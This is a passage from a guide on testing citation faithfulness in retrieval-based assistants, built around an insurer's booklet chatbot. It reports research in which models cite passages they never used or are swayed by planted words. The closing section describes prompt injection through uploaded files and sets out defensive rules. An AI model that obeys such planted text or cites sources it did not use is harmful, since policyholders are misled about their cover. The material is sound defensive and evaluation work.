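| ALCE citation precision | 60% |
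| ALCE citation recall | 50% |
| ALCE F1 | 55% |
| TREC 2024, sentences with citations only | 67% |
| TREC 2024, all sentences | 50% |
| Wu and colleagues, share of sentences graded 3 or higher | 75% |
| Wu and colleagues, share graded 4 or higher | 50% |
| Wu and colleagues, average grade as a share of 5 | 70% |
| Every claim supported, as in the joint score | 0% |

Under TREC scoring, the second sentence gets only half credit because the judges would read page 27 but not reach page 28. Two papers using different rules could therefore report 75% and 50% for the same answer, even though none of these rules is wrong.

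Changing the scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's precision metric and with a revised version. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 39.5 under ALCE's metric and 72.3 under the revision. Llama-2-7B scored 61.6 and 70.3, so it led by 22 points under ALCE's metric but trailed by 2 under the revision.

Papers also differ in their questions, the number of passages retrieved, how the software splits answers, and the judge. When a vendor quotes a citation score, the insurer should ask for the raw answers and score them itself or, better, run the vendor's product on the insurer's own 200 questions. The insurer should also save every answer its own assistant gives in a test and the pages the assistant received. If it later changes the judge or the rules, it can rescore the old answers to see how much of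 an apparent improvement came from the change in scoring.

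## What a high citation score leaves out

In the invented test of 200 questions, human judges found that 92% of the assistant's citations supported the claims they were attached to. The judges compared each claim with the cited page, so they couldn't see whether the model had used that page to write the claim, and they had no reason to look for pages that the assistant should have cited but didn't.

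### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. A correct citation is also faithful if the model received the passage and the passage had a causal effect on the claim.

One example is a question about the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife.

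| What the model does | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer in the first document and cites it | Yes | Yes |
| Already knows the answer and cites the first document because it agrees | Yes | No |
| Already knows the answer and cites the second document because the word "Berlin" appears in it | No | No |

The cases in the first two rows produce the same text, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the answer and its sources. A researcher has to change the model's input and see how the output changes. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the passage should change the answer or the evidence the model uses for it. Adding an irrelevant passage should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. Researchers have built a test for each of these expectations.

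### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, five Wikipedia passages per question. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to the end of a passage that didn't support the answer, and asked the question again. For example, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. After the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

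When the new answer repeated the original phrase, the model cited the planted passage 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated search. The rate was 57% if the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence and appended them to a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited for that sentence.

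| Dataset | Claims tested | Citation moved to the planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 864 | 2.9% |

The control is the same input without the four planted words. In this version of the test, that is the original input, and the model gives its original answer. The control rate is therefore zero, and the planted words caused all of the change.

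Results can be badly misleading without the control. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, which looks terrible. But the rate was 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the model cited.

Qwen's rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the two tests differed. Command R+ could add the planted passage to its original citations, as it did for Carl Weathers. Qwen had to replace its original citation with the planted passage, which probably made its test harder to fail.

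Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. One was 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth, and the experiment was large enough to probably detect a difference of about 7 points on any dataset. Training a model to answer more accurately therefore may not make it cite more faithfully.

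One objection to the planting test is that the planted passage now contains the words. The instructions told the model to answer only from the passages, so citing the planted one could count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but didn't check by hand how often it applies.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether the planted passage was enough to produce the answer by giving Command R+ only that passage. The model reproduced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% when it received passages it had originally cited. Most planted passages therefore didn't contain enough to produce the answer, though the low rate for the original passages suggests that the model's answers were unstable anyway.

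The objection doesn't make the new citations good. In one case, Qwen answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon. A reader who had only that summary couldn't confirm the claim. The article about Ledger was still in the input, though, and the model may have read the answer there and then cited the wrong passage, so the case doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

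The planting test therefore measures how easily matching words lead an assistant to cite a passage. That alone should worry the insurer, because nearly all the sentences in the older edition of its booklet also appear in the current one.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. After writing the answer, the model tended to write an opening bracket in the first case, which starts a citation, and a full stop in the second.

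The researchers then copied the internal values of one component at a time from one run into the other. They measured how strongly the model preferred the bracket to the full stop, and scored each component:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document)

A component scores 0 if copying it changes nothing and 1 if copying it fully restores the citation.

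Many components contributed to the citation. An early one helped match "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question, and later ones carried that match forward to the point where the model output either the bracket or the full stop. No component could restore the citation alone, but disrupting certain ones removed more than 60% of the effect. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although you would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there.

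Making some of these components 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. With several documents, though, strengthening components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%, so choosing which documents to cite may be quite a different problem from deciding whether to cite.

This fits the planting results, since a model that relies on matching names would be easy to distract with a few planted words. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with very short documents. They also didn't trace how it produced its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes.

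### Changing 14 days to 17

To find out whether an answer came from memory, the insurer can change the fact in the documents and see which version comes back. For the reporting limit, the test has three steps:

1. In a copy of the search index, change "14 days" to "17 days" in every passage, including headings, summaries and phrases such as "two weeks".
2. Ask how long a policyholder has to report water damage, without mentioning either number.
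3. If the answer is 17, the model used the passages. If it is 14, the model used its memory. If the answer contains both numbers or neither, the result is undecided.

The page-removal test shows whether the assistant refuses when the answer is missing, while this test shows whether it follows the passages or its memory when the two disagree.

*Cited but Unused*, a November 2026 study, ran this test on six open models. Each model was given 800 factual questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Most of the changes were to dates.

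| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited nearly all their claims, whether the claims came from memory or from the passages. The policyholder can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

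The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. The table uses changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and with changes of 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Some of these "memory" answers are a model rejecting an absurd date, which is reasonable. The insurer should therefore change 14 to 17 rather than to 140.

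The researchers at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true date in the title. This mistake raised the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%.

In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the date from the altered passages, added the one from its training, and warned that the source might be wrong. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages, and without them the model's memory rate would be 20.0%. An insurer whose booklet really said 17 days wouldn't want such warnings, because the policyholder would read that she has 17 days, or perhaps 14, and that the booklet may contain a mistake.

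The study covers only numbers, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Between 19% and 24% of the cases were undecided. Within the Qwen family the rate rose with size, but only testing would show whether that trend extends to today's leading models.

The share of claims that come from memory may also be lower for a private booklet than for Wikipedia. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages. Of the claims it could produce without them, 13.2% came from memory in the main test, compared with 2.9% of the claims it could not. A model is unlikely to have memorised one insurer's claims telephone number, but it may well have learned a reporting limit that many insurers use.

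### Detecting memory in a single answer

The substitution test gives an average rate. An insurer might prefer to flag each answer that came from memory before the policyholder sees it, but none of the methods in the study did this well enough.

The entailment models did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.53 across four checkers and six models. The researchers say that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with what it has written, which is a good explanation of why support checks fail in ordinary use. If the booklet and the model's memory both contain the figure 14 days, even a perfect support checker will pass a claim the model made from memory.

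It doesn't explain the result in this experiment. The researchers had removed the remembered value from the passages the checkers read, so a good checker should have rejected the memory claims. The chance-level scores mostly show that these entailment models overlook a changed date. A simple search for the number would have done far better. For Qwen2.5-7B, the claimed value appeared in the cited passage for none of the 35 memory claims and 96.5% of the cited-passage claims. But that search wouldn't help in a live product, where the passages still contain the original numbers.

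Context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. The simplest removes one passage at a time and records how much less likely the answer becomes. ContextCite removes many random combinations of text and fits a simple formula to estimate each part's contribution. With 64 combinations per claim, it scored an AUROC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as guessing (0.5). Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models.

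Removal works poorly for this purpose, as the booklet shows. Suppose the 14-day limit is on page 27, in a summary on page 6 and in the model's memory. Removing page 27 hardly makes "14" less likely, whichever source the model used the first time, because it can still get the number from the other two.

The best signals compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. They reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but only because the researchers specified which number to check. When the detector had to scan every number in the answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Many commercial models also don't provide access to the probabilities this method needs.

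Even the best detector mainly measures whether a model can produce a fact without the passages, and a model that can may still take its answer from them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but when given edited passages, it followed them for 191 of those values.

Whether to flag answers also depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a false flag costs 1 point and that missing a memory claim costs *c* points, so a correct flag saves *c*. If a share *p* of the flags are correct, the average flag is worth

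*cp* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive only if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If missing a memory claim is as bad as a false flag, more than half the flags have to be correct for flagging to help. The highest share of correct flags for any of the six models was 0.45, so flagging did more harm than good. If missing a memory claim is three times as bad, only a quarter of the flags have to be correct. Flagging then reduced the total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7.4% for the other five models.

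An insurer can therefore use the substitution test to find out which of its most important facts the assistant tends to give from memory, but it shouldn't label individual answers as coming from memory.

### Whether provenance matters if the page agrees

There is a reasonable case for ignoring whether an assistant drew its answer from the page it cites. If it answers "14 days" and page 27 of the current booklet gives that limit, the policyholder has the right answer and can confirm it. *Cited but Unused* argues that a page can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. That seems too strong for an insurance policy, because the booklet sets the limit however the model arrived at the number.

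Treating every answer from memory as an error would also confuse whether a statement is true with whether it is faithful to the retrieved evidence. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues criticise existing methods for often failing to separate the two.

Wallat and colleagues argue that people should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its source. This matters most in law and medicine, where a reader may not be able to check the content herself. If the model didn't use the source, readers can learn little from the source's reputation about how the model reached the answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model should then cite "model memory" or leave the citation out, but this requires the model or the software to detect when an answer came from memory, which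 the detection results show is hard.

This matters most because documents change. If the insurer shortens the limit from 14 days to 10 and the assistant answers this question from memory 8% of the time, about one in twelve policyholders who ask will get the old limit. The insurer could not have predicted this from last month's citation score. A number check would catch the error if the model cites a page that now gives 10 days, but not if it cites a leftover page with the old limit.

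Provenance also matters when a document contradicts common belief. If this insurer covers earthquakes and most others don't, a model that relies on memory is likely to misstate the terms that make this policy different.

Financial figures carry a similar risk. *NumLeak* (2026) tests whether a model returns memorised values when asked for a figure from a particular date. It mainly uses a widely used library of stock-market data, but also covers economic and climate data. If a company restates its 2024 revenue after a model has learned the original figure, an assistant for financial filings could give the old number and cite the filing that corrected it.

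So provenance matters little for a single supported answer, but knowing it helps predict which answers will go wrong later. The insurer should run the substitution test on terms it changes often and on terms that differ from those of other insurers.

### The right statement from the wrong year

A claim can match the cited page exactly and still be wrong because the page belongs to another edition or year. In *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, Sugue (2026) reports that Ben Faircloth of the AI company Seekr tested this problem by asking two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which look much the same from year to year.

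| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| The results of a search across all the statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

With similar statements added, Llama gave eight fewer correct answers and Qwen four fewer, although both models still had the right document. With only 80 questions, Qwen's drop could be partly luck. The fall in the last row is much larger, and most of it happened because the search picked the wrong statement. That row counts only the questions the models answered, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

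Seekr concluded from an attribution method that the models sometimes drew on the wrong document even when they had the right one. That explanation deserves some caution because attribution methods performed poorly at identifying provenance in *Cited but Unused*, but the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

An insurer can copy this design by asking the same questions with only the correct page, then with that page and its counterpart from the older edition, and finally with the ordinary search. If most of the drop in performance appears in the second step, the model is confusing the editions. If it appears in the third, the search needs fixing. Filtering by edition before the search should help with both problems.

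Other builders of financial assistants also treat the wrong year as a separate problem. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scanned Treasury records, instructs the agents to use the latest revision of a figure unless the question specifies a date or document, and warns against relying on the first matching value. In *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, one model looks for wrong years and mismatched periods after the answer has passed a check that the evidence supports it.

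Code can do part of this work, such as checking the edition of a booklet. For a financial filing, it can compare the year in the question with the year in the heading of the cited table column. Checking only the filing's year isn't enough, because an annual report usually prints last year's figures beside this year's.

### Missing exceptions, missing pages and mistakes in the booklet

A correctly cited answer of "14 days" has perfect citation precision even though it omits the exception for unoccupied homes. An answer that includes the exception but also cites an irrelevant page scores lower, so a builder who adjusts the prompt to raise precision may simply make the assistant write less.

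Citations of trivial details can raise the score too. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, but none to the answer, "three months". If all five citations are good, precision is 100%, but the reader still can't check the answer. The insurer should therefore mark which claim answers the question and report separately how often that claim has a good citation.

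A score based only on the cited pages also doesn't show whether the search missed a necessary page. To measure that, the insurer has to compare the search results with the answer key and record how often the results include every necessary page. If they do for only 85% of the questions, the assistant can't give a complete and properly cited answer to the other 15%, however well the model cites.

The booklet may also be wrong. Suppose the printer swapped two digits and page 27 gives the limit as 41 days. The assistant answers "41 days", the support checker passes it, and the cited page matches the one in the answer key. If staff copied the key's answers from the booklet, the test will also mark "41 days" as correct.

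Finding this mistake requires comparing the booklet with an outside source, such as the approved policy terms or the staff who wrote them. A contradiction within the booklet is easier to find. If the summary on page 6 still gives 14 days, software can list the two limits side by side for someone to resolve before the assistant goes live. Warnings like those from Qwen2.5-14B could also help. The insurer could run a model on each new edition and send any warnings to staff, who can judge whether an unusual limit is a misprint.

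### Whether anyone opens the page

A citation protects the policyholder only if she checks it or someone has checked it for her. Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, describes a review by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey of how people deal with false information from chatbots. They separate three things that earlier research often confuses: doubting an answer, checking it against another source, and relying on it in a decision. A policyholder may doubt "14 days" but be too busy to check, or trust it completely and never think to check.

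Citations might make a reader less careful. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading explanations increased people's trust, but they say the effect of misleading citations still needs testing.

Suppose policyholders open one citation in ten and, when they open one, notice an unsupported claim four times out of five. They would catch 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the unsupported claims. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, the support checker let through 10 unsupported claims among 865, and policyholders would catch about one of them. The insurer should replace the one in ten with its own figure, but it shouldn't count every opened page as a check, because some people will open the booklet for other reasons, such as to find a phone number.

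Opening the cited page helps even less with the other problems in this section. If the assistant cites the older edition for "21 days", a careful policyholder who opens the page finds "21 days" and feels reassured. The same happens if the assistant answered from memory and the page agrees, or if the exception is on the next page.

The link also has to work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% didn't open, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. An assistant that takes its links from stored records won't invent addresses, but its links will break if the insurer moves or deletes the file.

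Many policyholders won't open the page, so the product should show the important parts next to the answer. For the reporting limit, these are the quoted sentence, the name and date of the edition, and the exception for unoccupied homes. The date may help the policyholder notice that the assistant used an old booklet, and she can see the exception without turning to page 28.

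## Releasing and monitoring the assistant in a product

Policyholders will catch few of the assistant's mistakes, so the insurer has to find most of them itself. It will find many with its test set before release, but others will appear only when policyholders ask questions that nobody thought to include in the test set.

### Limits to set before release

The insurer should set separate limits for unsupported claims, missed refusals and false refusals, because they do different amounts of harm. A false refusal usually means the policyholder has to call the helpline, but a missed refusal can lead her to believe she has no earthquake cover when she does. The limit on unsupported claims should be stricter for those about cover, amounts and deadlines. An unsupported claim about a deadline can cost her thousands of pounds, while one about the helpline's opening hours mostly wastes her time.

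Suppose the insurer judges a missed refusal to be ten times as harmful as a false one. At the error rates in the 200-question test, if one real question in ten is unanswerable, 1,000 questions lead to 108 false refusals and 18 missed ones. Counting each false refusal as one unit of harm, the missed refusals do 180 units and the false ones 108, even though false refusals are six times as common.

A single limit on total harm would let one type of error increase while another decreases. Suppose a missed refusal counts ten times as much as a false one. If a new prompt cut false refusals from 108 to 48 but raised missed refusals from 18 to 24, the total would stay at 288, but six more people in every thousand would get an answer about their policy that the booklet doesn't support.

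The test also has to be large enough to show that the assistant meets each limit. An assistant that wrongly answers 5% of unanswerable questions has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of refusing all 50 in a test. The table gives the number of questions needed to bring this chance below 5%.

| Limit on the error rate | Questions needed if none fails | Questions needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
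| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Testing a 1% limit takes many cases, so the insurer should probably reserve it for claims about deadlines and cover. These numbers are for independent cases, so the insurer should take one claim from each answer.

Even a good test set won't include everything customers ask, so it makes sense to release the assistant in stages. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's hospitals did this with ChatEHR, which answers clinicians' questions from a patient's records. They started with 15 users, expanded to 150, and measured the unsupported claims in a month of real conversations before offering the tool to about 7,000 clinicians. An insurer could start with its helpline staff, who know the booklet well enough to notice a wrong answer.

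### Rerunning the test after every change

The insurer should rerun the same test set whenever the model, the prompt, the file reader or the documents change.

| What changed | What to do | What may have broken |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the full set, plus the page-removal and substitution tests | The balance between answering and refusing |
| Prompt | Run the full set | Questions unrelated to the one the new wording was meant to fix |
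| File reader | Compare the new text of some difficult pages with a saved copy, then run the full set | Table headings, footnotes and page numbers |
| Documents | Correct the answer key, then run the full set | Citations to moved pages, and leftover passages from the old edition |

When the documents change, the team has to update the answer key first. If the insurer adds a page about earthquakes, the assistant should no longer refuse the earthquake question, but scoring with the old key would penalise it for answering.

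A supplier can also update or retire a model on its own schedule. Shah and colleagues rerun the tests for ChatEHR's fixed tasks whenever this happens. They periodically extract some of the test patients' records again and compare them with the originals, which can reveal a fault in the data even if the model hasn't changed.

Comparing the two versions question by question is better than comparing their overall scores. If the joint score falls from 105 out of 150 (70%) to 96 (64%), the intervals around the two scores overlap, so the drop could look like chance. But if 12 questions that used to pass now fail and only 3 that used to fail now pass, the evidence of a real drop is stronger. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time.

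Some answers would differ between runs even without the change. A preprint by Bodanki and colleagues from August 2026, summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), examined a tool that summarises hospital records. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning. Short answers from a booklet will probably vary less, but the insurer should still ask each question several times. For a question about a deadline, one wrong answer in five runs is a failure, because some customers will get that answer.

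A builder who keeps adjusting the prompt until all 200 questions pass may barely improve the assistant's answers to other questions. The insurer can keep some questions hidden from the builder and use them only to decide whether to approve a release. Questions that expose mistakes later should join the visible set, so that the builder notices if those mistakes return.

### What to watch once customers are using it

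People should read a random sample of answers every week, with the cited pages open. Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. A fault that affects one answer in 500 has an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. The readers should therefore also check a separate batch of risky answers, such as those about deadlines, those that narrowly passed the support check, and those given after a customer objected to a refusal.

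Readers can trust fluent text too much. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot in which an AI tool drafted summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, although senior doctors reviewing the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. An insurer can measure this tendency by adding a few answers with known errors to the weekly sample and counting how many the readers catch.

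Teams need to track refusal rates by topic. Suppose a new file reader drops the page on water damage, and refusals on that topic jump from 4% to 30%. If one question in twenty is about water damage, the overall refusal rate rises by only 1.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss. A sudden fall can be just as serious. If the assistant stops refusing questions about earthquakes and nobody has added a page about them, it has probably started to answer from general knowledge.

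Software can check page links every night. It should open each cited file and confirm that the quoted sentence is still on the stated page, because a link that opens the wrong page doesn't cause a web server error.

Complaints and ratings are useful for finding individual faults but not for estimating how many there are. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 28 physicians tested at a European university hospital. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people started using it. Feedback fell after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring. If an insurer sees fewer complaints after launch, its users may simply have stopped reporting problems.

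A policyholder who gets a wrong deadline also has no reason to complain until the insurer rejects her claim, perhaps months later. When the insurer rejects a claim as late, it should look up what the assistant told that customer. That requires saving the question, the answer, the passages the model received, and the versions of the model, prompt and booklet. These records contain personal details, so the insurer has to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

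Refused questions can show what the booklet is missing. If forty people a month ask about legal expenses and the assistant refuses them all, someone should check whether the booklet contains the answer. If it does, the search or the model failed. If it doesn't, staff can write and approve a page on legal expenses, which will probably do more good than any change to the prompt.

When monitoring finds a problem, the insurer should be able to restore the previous version within minutes, or make the assistant refuse questions on a single topic and give the helpline number while staff fix it.

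### What is known about products in use

FinRAG-12B, the banking model whose refusal training was described earlier, is in use at more than 40 financial institutions. Katerenchuk and colleagues report that it raised the share of resolved queries by 7.1 percentage points, but they measured this at a single large US credit union, using a random sample of 3,297 queries from May to December 2025. Both models in the comparison used the same search pipeline and documents.

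| | Old model | FinRAG-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,044 | 2,253 |
| Resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Customers satisfied | 59.5% | 62.9% |

The rise in resolved queries is too large to be due to chance, but the paper doesn't describe randomly assigning customers to the two models, so the mix of questions may have differed between them. The change in satisfaction was not statistically significant.

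A query counts as "resolved" if it didn't go to a human, even if the customer left believing a wrong answer or the cited page didn't support the answer. If the assistant properly refuses and the customer then speaks to staff, the query doesn't count. A bank could therefore raise this measure by making its assistant refuse less often, even when the documents don't contain the answer. In the offline test, FinRAG-12B answered at least a third of the unanswerable questions, and such answers could easily count as resolved in production.

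Customers whose queries went unresolved also apparently rated the assistant less often, so the satisfaction figures make it look better than it was. With the old model, 65.0% of customers with resolved queries were satisfied, compared with 23.7% of those with unresolved ones. If both groups had been equally likely to give a rating, overall satisfaction would have been about 56%, not 59.5%.

Hospitals have published more about accuracy. Shah and colleagues analysed the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations from ChatEHR's first three months. On average, each summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one. Yet 72.6% of the ratings for requests to summarise a patient's history were positive, another sign that users' ratings are a weak check on accuracy. People who reviewed errors from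 the pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and misread care plans.

The hospital-records tool in the August 2026 preprint also writes summaries rather than answering questions. According to Yesil Science, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated it across seven hospitals. They used software to split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and check each one. The software flagged 11.79% of the claims. On average, the tool had used 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Notes in hospital records often repeat each other, so the tool may have missed much less than 94% of the useful information.

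Yesil Science goes too far in treating every flagged claim as fabricated. The software agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the claims in its validation test, but that test covered only five summaries. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) reports a Duke University trial of an assistant that cites the original record for each claim. Gao and colleagues also had a language model look for errors in the assistant's output, then checked every claim by hand for five patients. Most of the claims the model had flagged as errors were supported. The researchers' method and the one used for ChatEHR both derive from the VeriFact framework, so ChatEHR's figure of 2.33 may also be too high.

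The Scout trial is the strongest evidence here that such an assistant can help. Twenty clinical staff each worked through up to ten patient cases, half with Scout and half with the ordinary record system, in random order. The typical task took 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 minutes without it, a reduction of 37.6%. Senior physicians graded the results without knowing which tool each participant had used. Allowing for chance, accuracy with Scout was at most half a point worse on a ten-point scale. However, the participants were trained staff who had been told to verify their work, so the results may not apply to an insurer's customers, who have neither the training nor the instructions.

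The estimate that ChatEHR saves $2.2 million a year assumes that each query saves ten minutes, but the typical task in the Duke trial took less than ten minutes without any assistant.

In law, the best-known audit is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford-led study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues. They tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 questions and found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The rates describe products from early 2024, so they are too old to guide a choice between products today. The definition is still useful because it counts a true statement with a bad citation as an error.

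### Files from outside the company

So far the insurer has written every document the assistant reads. This changes when policyholders can upload repair estimates, or when the index includes pages from a broker's website. An outsider can then add text that the model will read, and a support check will pass a claim based on that text because the document does contain it.

Suppose a builder's estimate includes the sentence "Your insurer pays for all roof repairs in full." The policyholder asks whether her policy covers the roof, and the assistant answers yes, with a working link to page 2 of the estimate. The builder may have made an honest mistake, but the answer still misleads the policyholder. As the planting test showed, a few matching words can be enough for the assistant to cite a passage.

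A file can also contain text written for the model, rather than a human reader, to change how the assistant behaves. Researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives its instructions and the documents as one input and cannot reliably distinguish the insurer's instructions from those planted in a document.

The insurer should begin by allowing only named staff to add documents to the shared index, and the software should record who approved each file. A customer's uploads should go in a separate store that the assistant searches only in that customer's conversations, so that a bad upload can't mislead other customers.

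The software should also rank sources by authority. Code should reject any claim about cover, limits or deadlines unless it cites only the policy booklet or the customer's schedule. The builder's estimate can still support the claim that the builder quoted £4,000. Enforcing this in code is better than relying on the prompt, because a planted instruction could make the model ignore the prompt but can't change the code.

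The assistant should treat the text of documents as data, never as instructions. The software can mark where each passage starts and ends, and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. This helps but isn't guaranteed to work, so the insurer should also limit what the model can do if it is misled. An assistant that can approve claims, send emails or open other customers' files could do far more damage than one that can only answer questions wrongly, and any such action should require approval from a person or a fixed rule.

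Some files contain text that a program can extract but a person looking at the page can't see. The insurer can detect this text by running OCR on an image of the page and comparing the result with the extracted text. The insurer can test the other defences by uploading a harmless file that states, for example, that the reporting limit is 60 days. The assistant should still answer 14 days and cite the booklet.

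### Who answers for a wrong reply

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said the policy didn't apply after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week, but got no refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

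To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot, as it was for every other part of its website. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

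For the insurer, the second argument matters more. A link to the right page did not excuse Air Canada's wrong statement, so linking to the current booklet would probably not make an answer of "21 days" harmless. A support check might have stopped Air Canada's reply, since the linked page contradicted it.

A small-claims decision in British Columbia doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the outcome depended partly on how little evidence Air Canada offered. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but it had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could produce its release limits, test results and corrections would at least have some evidence of care to offer. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract for its flights, but never supplied the relevant part, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether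 a clear disclaimer would have protected it. The case also didn't settle whether a company can recover its losses from the supplier of its chatbot, so an insurer should cover this in its contract with the supplier.
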